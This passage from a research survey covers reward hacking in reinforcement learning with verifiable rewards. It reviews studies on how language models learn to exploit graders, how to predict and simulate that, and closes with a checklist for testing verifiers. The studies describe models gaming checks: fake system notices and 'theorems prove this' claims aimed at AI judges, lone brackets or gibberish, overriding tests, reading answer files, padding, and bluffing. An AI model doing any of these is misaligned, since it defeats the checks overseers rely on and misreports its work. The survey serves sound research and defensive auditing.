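A strategy learned in training may not carry over to a new environment either. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter model the code of a function and asked for inputs that would produce a given output. After RLVR, the model worked backwards through the code in 85% of its responses on tasks like those in training, and was about 90% accurate. On three harder variations, it worked backwards less than half the time and often tried possible inputs one by one instead. Accuracy fell to 6% on the hardest variation. Adding training tasks with only one valid answer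 nearly doubled how often the model worked backwards.

This evidence comes from a synthetic task and one main model, but it suggests that skill at solving honest problems doesn't automatically carry over to attacking an unfamiliar grader. It also shows how much the mix of training tasks can matter. If a model fails to transfer a strategy after one run, a developer can't conclude that the exploit is out of reach, because a different set of tasks might teach the strategy in a more general form.

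### Testing the exploit itself

Few studies seem to have directly tested whether reinforcement learning can find exploits that a base model fails to produce in a large sample. The number-puzzle experiments by Khalifa and colleagues come close, because several models learned to hack only after fine-tuning on examples that included a few hacks. This is consistent with the exploit being outside those models' support until fine-tuning added it. But the experiments don't rule out that longer training, different prompts or useful intermediate rewards could have had the same effect.

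A stronger test would use an environment with a known exploit and measure how often the base model produces it with the same prompts, tools and sampling settings used in training. Several training runs would then reward only the complete exploit, while others would also reward its first step. If the exploit emerged mainly in the second group, the reward for the first step would be the likely cause.

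Developers can use part of this test before an ordinary run, but finding no exploit in the samples is weaker evidence than it looks. If an exploit doesn't appear in N independent samples, its probability could still be as high as about 3/N, at the 95% confidence level. After 10,000 samples without the exploit, that limit is about three in 10,000, and an exploit at that rate would appear about 23 times on average in 76,800 rollouts. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about three million samples, and a person or an automated check has to recognise the exploit if it appears.

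Testing the steps separately takes far fewer samples. For the two-step exploit, a developer could take 10,000 samples from the normal starting point and another 10,000 with the first step already complete. Each set would contain about ten successes, enough to estimate roughly that the whole exploit has a one-in-a-million probability. The second set also shows how common the exploit would become if training made the first step routine. Repeating the test during the training run would show whether that is happening. This method only works for exploits whose steps the developer has thought of.

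## Predicting which loophole a training run will find first

A verifier can have many flaws, and developers may not have time to fix them all before training. An exploit is harmful only if the model produces it and the verifier accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore rank exploits by exposure, which is how often the model produces an exploit multiplied by how often the verifier accepts it.

### How an exposure audit works

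The team tested this ranking with language models as verifiers. These judges compare an answer with a reference solution, but some of them also accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as correct. The audit has five steps:

1. List candidate exploits. The team took 14 types from earlier research and fixed one piece of text to represent each.
2. Measure how often the starting policy produces each type. The team sampled 4,000 answers, about 5% of the number in one training run.
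3. Submit each text to the judge as the answer to 471 problems, and record how often the judge accepts it.
4. Multiply the two rates. Multiplying again by 256, the number of answers per training step, gives the expected number of accepted exploits per step.
5. Rank the exploits by this number.

The table shows two runs that used the same judge. In each run, the team had taught the policy two exploits before reinforcement learning began.

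| Run | Exploit | Share of policy's answers | Judge accepts | Exposure per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Claim that "advanced algorithms" confirm the answer | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 |
| A | Claim that theorems prove the answer | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 |
| B | Claim that theorems prove the answer | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 |
| B | Fake system notice telling the judge to accept | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 |

The highest exposure in run A is 0.0213 × 0.61 × 256, or about 3.33. In both runs, the exploit with the higher exposure took hold first, at step 60. The team had predicted steps 82 and 84, with 90% prediction windows of 44 to 153 and 45 to 158. A developer looking only at acceptance would have expected the theorem claim to take hold first in run A, and one looking only at frequency would have expected the fake notice to do so in run B.

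### Results from the 36 main runs

In the main experiment, Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems in 36 runs of 300 steps each. In each run, the only reward came from one of seven judges, while a hidden rule-based checker recorded which accepted answers were wrong. The team counted an exploit as established when its share of test answers had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests.

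Exploits took hold in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first exploit to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. It also had the highest acceptance rate in six of those runs and the highest frequency in two, but in five it had neither.

Acceptance alone was more useful for predicting whether an exploit would take hold at all. When an exploit that took hold was compared with one that didn't, the successful one had higher exposure about 97% of the time, higher acceptance 94% of the time and higher frequency 85% of the time. The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide. One judge with a balanced accuracy of 0.979 was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while a judge with 0.933 was exploited in only one of three. Ordinary answers almost never consist of a lone bracket, so accuracy on them is little help in predicting how a judge would treat one.

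The 12 successes are weaker evidence than they look because those runs started from only three fine-tuned models. Six further runs, including A and B, each had a separate starting model. The team chose pairs of exploits for which exposure predicted a different winner than acceptance or frequency did, and the exploit with higher exposure won in all six runs. But its exposure was more than twice its rival's each time, so these runs provide little evidence about whether exposure predicts the winner when the two values are close.

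In four other runs, the team blocked one exploit with a rule and predicted which exploit would take hold first. Predictions based on exposure were correct in three of them. In the two runs where the rule blocked the exploit that had previously taken hold first, another took hold only 10 and 20 steps later than the original had.

### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

Exploits took hold only in runs on hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. Twelve pairs of runs differed only in problem difficulty, and in seven of those pairs an exploit took hold on the hard problems but not on the easy ones. Exploits with exposures as high as 9.4 did not take hold on easy problems.

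Part of the reason is that GRPO gives an accepted answer a larger advantage when few others in its group pass, which is more likely on hard problems. The judge in run A accepted the "advanced algorithms" claim 61% of the time but only about 22% of all answers, so the exploit did much better than average. On easy problems, the vulnerable judges accepted 61% to 67% of all answers, so an exploit with the same acceptance rate would have done no better than average.

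Lyu and colleagues include this competition in a second score,

p(a − q) / √(q(1 − q)),

where p is the exploit's frequency, a is its acceptance rate, and q is the acceptance rate of all answers. For a = 61%, the part after p is about 0.94 when q is 22% and −0.06 when q is 64%. The second score was slightly better than exposure at separating exploits that took hold from those that didn't, though it also named only three of the four winners in the runs with a blocked exploit.

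Independent evidence supports a rule of this kind. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which the verifier wrongly accepted answers with certain features. The damage tracked the feature's initial frequency multiplied by the extra reward it brought. When the word "python" triggered acceptance, accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. The model did not learn to exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because its advantage was too small.

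The hard and easy problems in the exposure study came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap. The hard set also left out problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts, where honest answers would compete even less with the loophole.

### The exploits had to be planted

Only 19 of the original model's 174,760 answers used any of the 14 exploits. Even if a judge accepted all 19, their combined exposure would be about 0.03, while the lowest exposure of any exploit that took hold in the main runs was 1.92. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 examples, about a quarter of which they had replaced with exploits. In the six two-exploit runs, the share was a more realistic 3% to 3.8%. No exploit took hold in the three control runs without planted examples.

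The study is therefore good evidence about which exploit wins once a model produces several fairly often, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training reaches that point. The control runs lasted only 300 steps, and extending the team's timing formula to an exposure of 0.03 gives about 11,000 steps. That extrapolation goes far beyond the data, but R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with twice as many outputs per step.

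*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), by the AI company Prime Intellect, also suggests that rare exploits mostly need more time. The company trained a one-billion-parameter model to write stories about an ancient forest while secretly rewarding a particular word. "Forgotten" appeared in 7.8% of stories at the start and in half of them after 11 steps. "Copper" started at 0.31% and took 45 steps to reach half. "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and had reached 47.7% by step 100, when training stopped.

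The starting rates for "copper" and "Tuesday" correspond to two appearances and one appearance, respectively, in 640 stories, so the comparison is rough. Adding a word to a story is also much easier than breaking a test environment. Still, "Tuesday" shows that an output seen perhaps once in hundreds of samples can become common within 100 steps.

### What happens after the first exploit

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it becomes less useful as training changes that policy. In three of the six two-exploit runs, the second exploit took hold 10, 20 or 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by step 300. The second exploit had a higher acceptance rate each time, so it could displace the first as long as the policy still produced it. In run A, the theorem claim had the higher acceptance rate but had disappeared from the policy's answers, so the first exploit stayed.

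Exposure is also an average over prompts, so it doesn't show whether the same exploit works on many of them. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) isolated this factor in *Wrong the Same Way*, using a tiny model and 64 multiplication problems. They varied how many problems had the same accepted wrong answer, and kept the verifier's overall error rate fixed by having it accept exactly one wrong answer per problem.

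Before training, wrong answers made up about 13% of the answers the verifier accepted. After training, the share was 2.5% on average when each accepted wrong answer worked on only one problem, and 16% when the same wrong answer worked on all 64. This is probably because all problems update the same parameters, so when the verifier accepts or rejects an answer on one problem, that answer becomes more or less likely on the others too. When Li and colleagues gave each problem separate parameters, the number of problems sharing an answer no longer mattered.

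One of the ten runs ended at 56%, which pulled the average up to 16%, while the median was 11%. Training step size also affected whether hacking rose or fell overall, but hacking was more common with a widely shared wrong answer at every step size that allowed stable training. A developer comparing two exploits with equal exposure should therefore worry more about one that works on every task, such as exiting early with a success code, than about one that needs a different trick for each task.

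### Simulating a run before training

An exposure ranking does not show how long a developer can train before hacking dominates. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) define onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled rollouts hack. They collected 325 training runs on programming problems, with Qwen models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. In most runs, the model could pass by writing its own version of the function that ran the tests. In the rest, it could hardcode the examples shown in the prompt.

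Their simulator does not model the network's parameters. For each prompt, it tracks the shares of rollouts that are correct, hacks, or anything else, and repeats two operations:

1. Draw a simulated batch of rollouts from the current shares.
2. Use the batch to update the shares for every prompt.

In simplified form, the update is

S(t + 1) ∝ α(B) · S(t) + β(B).

S(t) is the current set of shares and B is the batch. The multiplier α strengthens or weakens behaviour that a prompt already produces, while β adds behaviour as a result of the update. Both depend on results from all the prompts in the batch, so a hack that succeeds on one prompt can spread to others. The symbol ∝ means the simulator rescales the resulting shares to add up to one.

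Suppose 10% of rollouts on a prompt are correct, 1% are hacks and 89% are other failures. If α multiplies the hack share by 1.5 and β adds two percentage points, hacks rise to 3.5%, or about 3.4% after the shares are rescaled to sum to 100%. The full version applies the same kind of update to log-odds and weights each rollout by its reward relative to others on the same prompt. Deng and colleagues learn α and β from a few real runs, then simulate each new training plan 100 times to get a range of steps at which hacking is likely to begin.

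In the main test, the simulator was fitted to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, all with one training plan, and then used to predict onset for the larger model under eight plans. On average, the predicted median onset was off by 11.3%. Using five real runs of each plan to predict five others gave an error of 23.5%, which shows how much onset varies by chance. The simulator's ranking of the plans correlated at 0.85 with the real ranking.

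The 11.3% average includes one plan, with a lower learning rate, on which both methods had an error of exactly zero. This was probably because hacking never reached half of the rollouts, in which case the study records the last step as the onset. Without that plan, the simulator's average error is 12.9%, still much lower than the error from five real runs.

Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to choose four orders for the training prompts, then tested them in real training against a random order and three simple rules, such as putting easy prompts first. Onset came 96.6% later on average with the four chosen orders, so a run that would have reached it at step 100 would instead reach it at about step 197. The share of correct, honest solutions before onset was also 4.7% higher in relative terms. The new orders delayed onset but did not remove the loophole.

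Putting easy prompts first made hacking start earlier than many other orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard prompts for later, and correct solutions to those are too rare to compete much with hacks. Sampling more rollouts per prompt also made hacking start earlier, probably because a larger sample is more likely to contain a rare hack.

### Why a higher starting rate can mean later hacking

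Deng and colleagues found that a policy that hacks more before training doesn't necessarily reach onset sooner. This seems to conflict with the exposure study, in which the starting frequency was one of two inputs to a successful prediction.

But the two studies compare different things. Lyu and colleagues compare exploits within one run, where the starting policy, judge, prompts and training settings are the same for every exploit. Deng and colleagues compare runs in which the policy or the settings differ, so the speed at which a hack grows can also differ between runs.

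Suppose one policy starts with hacks in 0.2% of its rollouts and another in 0.1%. If the odds of a hack rise by 5% per step in the first run and 10% in the second, the first run reaches onset after about 130 steps and the second after about 70. Within either run, a hack that started out more common would still reach onset before a rarer one that grew at the same rate.

In Prime Intellect's experiments, more common secret words generally took over sooner when only the word changed. When the team kept the word "silver" and changed how it scored the visible writing task, the word took 38 to 77 steps to reach half of the responses. It spread fastest when a response had to pass every check to score at all, which the model almost never managed, and slowest when the model could improve its visible score gradually.

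The exposure study also found limits to how well starting rates predict when an exploit will take hold. Its formula was fitted to runs with many planted exploits. In runs with only two, exploits took hold earlier than predicted, at 0.62 to 0.73 times the predicted step, although all six cases fell within the 90% window. A developer can therefore use exposure to decide which known flaw to fix first, but comparing training plans requires reference runs or a simulator fitted to such runs.

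### Estimating exploits too rare to sample

Both methods need an estimate of how often the starting policy hacks, which is hard to get when it almost never does. EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, tried to study such rare exploits using programming tasks with 26 kinds of deliberate flaw. The group's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models produced little hacking unless the prompt asked for it.

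The team then fine-tuned models on examples of some exploits and tested them on others. When the prompt explicitly asked for hacks, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new exploits. Without that request, GPT-OSS hacked in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. Two models with similar ability to hack can therefore differ greatly in how often they do so unprompted.

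In a later study, EleutherAI tried to estimate low hacking rates in GPT-OSS 20B as fine-tuning taught it to exploit flaws. The researchers started the model's reasoning with a few words that tended to lead to an exploit, then corrected for how unlikely the model was to write those words itself. If the model has a one-in-a-million chance of writing an opening, and that opening leads to an exploit 10% of the time, it adds one in ten million to the total rate. With this method, a developer doesn't have to wait for the model to produce the opening by chance.

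The estimates were much too low early in training. For the first saved copy of the model, the method estimated about three exploits per billion attempts, while ordinary sampling found about three per 10,000. The openings all suggested cheating, but most early exploits came from reasoning that didn't mention it. At the third copy, nearly two-thirds of the 56 exploits involved reasoning with no words such as "cheat" or "bypass". At the fifth, about 17% of 192 did. An audit that looks only for deliberate cheating could therefore miss the accidental successes that training reinforces first.

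The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. It perfectly separated six cases in which a type of exploit became common from ten in which it didn't. But only two of those ten came from the model trained on exploits. The other eight came from models trained on unrelated material, which EleutherAI says made the task much easier than predicting the outcome of a real reinforcement-learning run.

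### Agents that discover a hack over several games

Short tests can also miss an exploit that a model needs time to find. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted hacks in text games and automatically recorded when an agent used one. In one experiment, agents played ten consecutive games of Wordle, a word-guessing puzzle, and remembered the earlier ones. A file on each agent's simulated computer contained the answer.

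The agents often played several games before they first opened the file, but after that they almost always opened it again. Their parameters did not change, so the repetition came from what they remembered. Part of the pattern may also reflect differences between models, since a model that hacks once is probably more inclined to hack in general. Two of the five models in the wider study never hacked in this setup.

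The effect on an audit could still be large. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of discovering a hack in each game and uses it in every game from then on. A test of single games would find a hack rate of 5%, but in ten-game sessions the agent would use the hack in about 24% of games. The audit should therefore use sessions as long as those in training and keep the same memory between tasks. It should also include hard tasks, because Roth and colleagues found that most models hacked more as the games became harder.

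### Exploits missing from the list

The exposure study used a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, and the SimHack runs used models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, so it isn't clear how well either method would work for much larger models. Lyu and colleagues note that larger policies may find exploits outside their 14 types. The simulator also needs labelled hacks from earlier runs in the same environment, and no one has shown that it can predict a new kind of loophole.

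Finding an unlisted exploit requires a check besides the verifier and the training logs, such as a person reading some of the accepted outputs. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that if the verifier is the only source of feedback on correctness, even a complete record of the outputs, scores and parameter updates isn't enough to identify which accepted outputs are wrong. The same record is consistent with more than one way of dividing the outputs into correct and incorrect.

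The exposure study gives a rough idea of how many accepted outputs to read. At the lowest exposure that led to exploitation in the main runs, about two of every 256 outputs were accepted exploits. If the judge accepts 22% of all outputs, exploits make up about 3.4% of the accepted ones, and a random sample of 100 accepted outputs would include at least one exploit about 97% of the time. At an exposure of 0.03 per 256 outputs, which might matter in a much longer run, a reader would need about 6,000 accepted outputs for a 95% chance of seeing one. The reader would also have to recognise the exploit, which is easy for a lone bracket but much harder for a program that fails only on unusual inputs.

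## Finding the weaknesses that verifiable rewards expose

DeepSeek chose verifiable rewards partly to avoid reward hacking, yet many of the hacks described so far got past checks of this kind. Unit tests are safer in one respect than a network trained to predict human preferences, because flattery can't change their results. But they check only the code's behavior, so they can't penalize a lookup table as cheating, as a preference model might.

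Six features of RLVR could make hacking more likely:

- The check covers the result and ignores the method.
- In tool-using tasks, the check often runs on a machine where the model can read or change files. Under RLHF, an answer can't alter the preference model that scores it.
- Honest and dishonest passes earn the same score.
- Checks are cheap to run, so developers can train for a long time.
- The prompts are hard, so honest attempts often fail.
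- Developers often drop the KL penalty for moving away from the base model.

Some of these explanations are still conjecture. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a study of science benchmarks, suggests that rewarding final answers teaches models to guess and then check the guess, because giving up earns no reward. The study does not claim to have shown this, and it names a controlled training experiment as the natural next step.

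### Two checks for the same puzzle

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment of this kind with logic puzzles about trains. The model reads descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and has to write a rule that separates them, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The usual check tests the rule on the same trains, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound ones by name. Models sometimes disguised such a list as a rule. GPT-5, for example, once wrote that a train is eastbound if it has any one of several individually named cars.

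A stricter check renames every train and car, leaves properties such as colour unchanged, and applies the same answer to the renamed puzzle. The rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because the names in it no longer exist.

The team trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, changing only the check that set the reward. When the usual check set the reward, the model's reward and its score on the stricter check rose together until about step 250, then diverged, ending about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. When the stricter check set the reward, the gap stayed near zero.

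This is good evidence that the weak check caused the hacking, though it comes from one run per check and one kind of puzzle. The stricter check also looks only at the answer, not the model's reasoning. It works because it tests the answer in a case where the shortcut fails, so checking results can be enough if the check covers such cases.

### Rising reward with falling correctness

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* shows how giving honest and dishonest passes the same score can make a model worse. Suppose the verifier accepts a share p of all outputs, and a share q of the accepted outputs are hacks. If the verifier accepts every correct output, the share of all outputs that are correct is p(1 − q). If training raises p from 60% to 90% while q rises from 30% to 60%, correct outputs fall from 42% to 36% of the total, but the reward rises because it measures only p.

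In an idealised version of training with exact, continuous updates, two effects determine whether q grows. First, hacks contribute to each update in proportion to their share of accepted outputs, so common hacks get more reinforcement. Second, an update that favours correct outputs over rejected ones can also favour hacks, an effect the paper calls leakage. For example, teaching a model to get the last digits of an answer right also makes outputs with only the last digits right more likely. Leakage can also disfavour hacks, which slows or reverses their growth.

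In a simple simulation, correctness depended heavily on the share of accepted outputs that were hacks at the start. Correctness improved when that share was 10%, rose and then fell when it was 30%, and fell throughout when it was 50%.

The team also trained a small language model to replace the digits in a sequence by given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the right ending. Before reinforcement learning, the team fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct answers, hacks and answers the verifier would reject. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. When the team instead audited a random quarter of the accepted outputs and used the true labels to correct the updates, 95.2% of answers were correct. The hint and the planted hacks made cheating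 very easy, so the experiment illustrates the mechanism but can't be used to estimate how often it occurs in ordinary training.

### Verdicts that pay without proof

A check may also be unable to confirm an honest answer. Tests can prove that a program has a bug, but not that it has none. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studied the effects of rewarding the claim that a test can't confirm.

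In their coding task, a model earned b for calling a program correct, with no check. It earned r for calling a program buggy, but only if it also gave an input that exposed the bug. Falsely calling a buggy program correct therefore always earns b. An honest attempt earns pr on average, where p is the probability that the model's proposed input exposes the bug. The model should stay honest when pr is greater than b. For a coding model that started at p = 0.735, r has to be more than about 1.36 times b.

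Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule in seven conditions, covering logic problems, code, and a reward for saying "I don't know" in school mathematics. No run with pr/b above 1 ended with the model bluffing almost all the time. Some runs slightly below 1 also stayed honest, because the model got better at honest attempts before bluffs replaced them. To check this explanation on the logic problems, the team ran a control that rewarded honest attempts at random, with the same average reward at the start. In the control, getting better at the problems didn't raise the reward, and every run with pr/b below 1 collapsed into bluffing.

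Raising r too far caused the opposite error. At pr/b = 3, two coding models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct. A developer therefore has to set the two rewards to suit the model's current ability, which changes during training.

### Seven ways for a verifier to be wrong

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task in which they could calculate every output's true score. In the task, a model explains why an access-control policy allowed or blocked an action, citing features such as the user's role. The policy covers 124,416 possible situations, and a program can determine exactly which features led to each decision.

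The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with either an exact verifier or one of seven flawed ones. The table gives the model's true score on policies it had not seen. Before reinforcement learning, that score was 0.731. Where the table gives two scores, the team ran the training twice.

| Verifier | True score after training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 | Explanations improved |
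| Asks only whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 | Model cited extra features |
| Rewards real reasons but ignores extra ones | 0.692 | Model cited extra features |
| Checks only the decision, "allow" or "block" | 0.714 | Learning nearly stopped |
| Misreads each feature's citation 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 | Noise swamped the signal |
| Lacks one rule of the policy | 0.875, 0.840 | Little or no harm |
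| Treats similar features as the same | 0.844, 0.806 | Little harm |
| Uses a language model to read the citations | 0.865 | No measurable harm |

The second verifier in the table gave a score of 0.940 to the model whose true score had fallen to 0.667. In one late example, the model cited eight features when only three had determined the decision. Extra features carried no penalty, and citing nearly every feature guaranteed that the list was sufficient.

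Training with the verifier that checked only the decision didn't produce this padding. Nearly every output already had the right decision, so the outputs in a group usually got the same score, and 137 of the 150 steps gave the model nothing to learn from. A verifier that ignores the method therefore leads to hacking only if the model can also find a behaviour that scores better than its honest attempts, as the lists of trains did on hard puzzles.

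The team also measured how often verifiers ranked the worse of two explanations higher. In a test before training, the sufficiency check did so 21% of the time. After training, the team ran a second test using policies like those in the training set, and the language-model judge made this error 9% of the time. At the same error rate, verifiers that tended to overrate explanations did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that tended to underrate them. A second set of runs gave a ratio of 3.2, but both estimates are so uncertain that only the direction is reliable.

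The amount of damage did not replicate well. In ten further comparisons with different software and two models, the sufficiency check always did some harm, but the loss ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally. None of the explanations the team tested accounts for the difference.

### Test suites with ordinary gaps

Arunkumar and colleagues weakened their verifiers on purpose, but test suites in everyday use have gaps too. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites an audit by Rajan of two public coding benchmarks, in which the tests for 25% to 28.5% of the tasks examined accepted at least one wrong solution. Zhang then tested how such gaps affect training and preregistered the main analyses.

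Two groups of five runs trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on the same 250 short Python tasks, with 400 steps per run. One group used the tasks' original tests, about three per task, and the other replaced them with about 105 others per task.

The weaker tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points but had almost no effect on performance on new problems. The models trained on the larger test suite scored only 0.20 points higher on those problems. The true gap was below 0.75 points with 95% confidence, well within the 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable difference.

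False passes didn't become more common during training either, even when Zhang trained the model for twice as long. The model was already writing the same wrong programs before reinforcement learning. Zhang later examined all 2,821 false passes in the main set of runs and found that about 48% were actually wrong programs, so training did reward real bugs. Two other small models also showed no increase in false passes.

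One likely reason is that each wrong program worked on only one task. In the largest category of errors, all 55 wrong programs were different. In Li and colleagues' multiplication experiment, described earlier, accepted errors mostly faded when each worked on a single problem but persisted when the same error worked on many. Zhang's result is therefore reassuring about scattered gaps in a test suite, at least for small models and short runs. It is much weaker evidence about an exploit that works on every task, such as editing the tests.

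### Rules, model judges and rubrics

Verifiers for mathematics answers can be hand-written rules or language models. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*. When three popular rule-based verifiers accepted an answer, it was correct more than 99% of the time. But rule-based verifiers rejected 14% of correct answers on average, because they can fail to recognize that answers such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes" are equivalent. They rejected correct answers more often when the answers came from stronger models.

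To recover these answers, the team had a language model judge whatever the rules rejected. With a 1.5-billion-parameter judge, the trained policy averaged 58.3 on benchmarks, compared with 55.1 under the rules alone. The team then fine-tuned the judge, which improved its accuracy on a fixed set of answers. But when they trained a policy with the fine-tuned judge, the reward jumped at around step 450, while GPT-4o's assessment of the policy did not. The policy had learned to answer with a lone "{" or a long string of gibberish. Under the rules alone, the reward stayed close to GPT-4o's assessment throughout training.

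Fine-tuning had made the judge easier to fool with some kinds of junk answer. Openings such as "As an AI assistant, I know the answer is correct" fooled it 35% of the time, up from 22%. But training with a different judge showed no sign of hacking, even though that judge accepted such openings 22% of the time. A weakness found in testing is a warning, but the policy may not find it during training.

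Rubrics extend this kind of checking to open-ended questions. A rubric lists criteria for a good answer, and a language model acts as a judge, deciding whether the answer meets each one. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong judge. At regular intervals, they had three frontier models check the criteria that the judge had newly credited, and measured the share that all three rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

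The weak judge typically credited answers that met only part of a criterion, or that implied something the criterion required them to state. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistake, but about a seventh as often. Training made these mistakes more frequent without changing their type.

Training with a stronger judge didn't make up for what the rubric left out. Frontier models that used the rubric preferred the trained model, while those that judged without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete than the original's, but less accurate and less concise. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that rewarding answers for including certain content encourages longer answers with more claims, though their evidence is correlational.

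### Which causes researchers have tested

Several of these hacks took time to appear. The train lists spread after about step 250 and the gibberish after about step 450, so researchers would have missed them in shorter runs. Helff and colleagues found no shortcuts by Olmo-3 32B on 1,000 puzzles, but 13 by Olmo-3.1 32B, which had more reinforcement learning. That comparison covers only one pair of models and a small number of shortcuts.

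The evidence on difficulty is more mixed. In the exposure study described earlier, exploits took hold only on hard problems. Across the models that Helff and colleagues tested, 458 shortcuts came from the harder half of the puzzles and 40 from the easier half, although one small model, GPT-5 nano, produced most of them. Khalifa and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they tested their number-puzzle models on other programming tasks. All the models cheated less often on the harder LeetCode problems than on HumanEval. On LeetCode, 14% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's solutions that passed the visible tests were cheats. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that harder problems also make cheating harder to carry out. Greater difficulty probably encourages hacking only when the hack itself remains easy.

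| Possible cause | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| The check ignores the method | Tested. A stricter check of the result prevented the train lists, but checking only the decision stalled learning in the access-control task. |
| Honest and dishonest passes score the same | True by definition for a pass/fail reward. Experiments confirm that correctness can fall while reward rises. |
| The model can read or change files | Observed in real training runs, but not isolated in any of these experiments. |
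| Long runs | Partly tested. Some hacks appeared midway through training, but Zhang found no growth after doubling the length. |
| Hard prompts | Tested, with mixed results. |
| No KL penalty | Conjecture on this evidence. Zhang trained without the penalty and saw no growth in false passes, but did not compare runs with and without it. |

### What is new compared with RLHF

Learned reward models had the same basic problem before RLVR became common. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured it using a separate "gold" reward model as a stand-in for true quality. The damage grew as the optimisation became stronger. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) cites their work as evidence that optimising hard against a fixed, imperfect reward model leads to reward hacking.

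With learned reward models and AI judges, reward hacking usually appears as padding and flattery. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reproduced similar behaviour by giving a judge one known bias at a time, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves. Hacking appeared in six of eight combinations of bias and task, starting between steps 68 and 478. It tended to start sooner when the favoured feature already occurred in good answers. On a health benchmark, a model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without the self-praise bonus, and 36.1 after training with it.

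It is hard to say whether RLVR produces more hacking than RLHF. None of the studies above trained the same model on the same tasks, once with human preferences and once with a program's verdict. Developers often limit training on preference scores because hacking sets in, as DeepSeek did with R1, so the hacking they see reflects shorter training. The comparison by Huang and colleagues suggests that exact rules can be harder to hack than a learned judge when the answers are short and easy to check. But developers can train for much longer against a check that is easy to run and seems reliable, which gives the model more chances to find whatever the check misses.

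The hacks seen under verifiable rewards overlap a good deal with those seen under ordinary RLHF. Padding appeared in the access-control task even though a program calculated the reward, because that program ignored irrelevant citations. Hacks that act on the environment, such as editing a test file or copying an answer from a build directory, are the clearest new element, because ordinary RLHF gives the model no files to use.

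Some hacks are also easier to see under RLVR. A program can count edited test files, but flattery is often hard to tell apart from politeness. Part of the apparent rise in hacking may therefore come from better measurement. However, a verifiable reward doesn't guarantee that hacks will be visible. The wrong programs in Zhang's study looked like honest attempts, and GPT-5's list of cars looked like a rule.

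### A checklist for inspecting a verifier

1. Change details that shouldn't matter, such as names, and check the same answer again. Renaming the trains exposed the lists that Helff and colleagues found.
2. Submit junk, including single symbols, gibberish and claims that the answer is correct. Such answers fooled the judge that Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned to be more accurate.
3. Submit correct answers in unusual formats. The rule-based verifiers in the same study rejected 14% of correct answers.
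4. Add irrelevant material to a good answer. If the score doesn't fall, training may reward padding, as it did for Arunkumar and colleagues.
5. Give the verifier pairs of answers of known quality, and count how often it prefers the worse one. Arunkumar and colleagues found overrating more damaging than underrating.
6. Sample solutions from the starting model and run the accepted ones through a larger set of tests. Zhang took 16 samples per task, and the results predicted fairly well which tasks would pay for wrong programs during training (a rank correlation of 0.80).
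7. Look for any verdict that pays without proof, and compare its payment with the average payment for an honest attempt. Bottman and Oblomkov found that no run ended in near-constant bluffing when the honest attempt paid more at the start.
8. Ask some judges to compare answers without seeing the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues found that these judges preferred the untrained model.
9. Check whether the model can edit anything that determines its score. In the number puzzles that Khalifa and colleagues used, one model ended up overriding the test almost every time.
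10. Track how often every output in a group gets the same score. In the access-control task, a perfect reward hid 137 steps without any learning signal.
11. Label some accepted outputs by a separate method throughout the run. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, a model with 99.4% acceptance was correct only 2.2% of the time.

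## Measuring how often trained models exploit their graders

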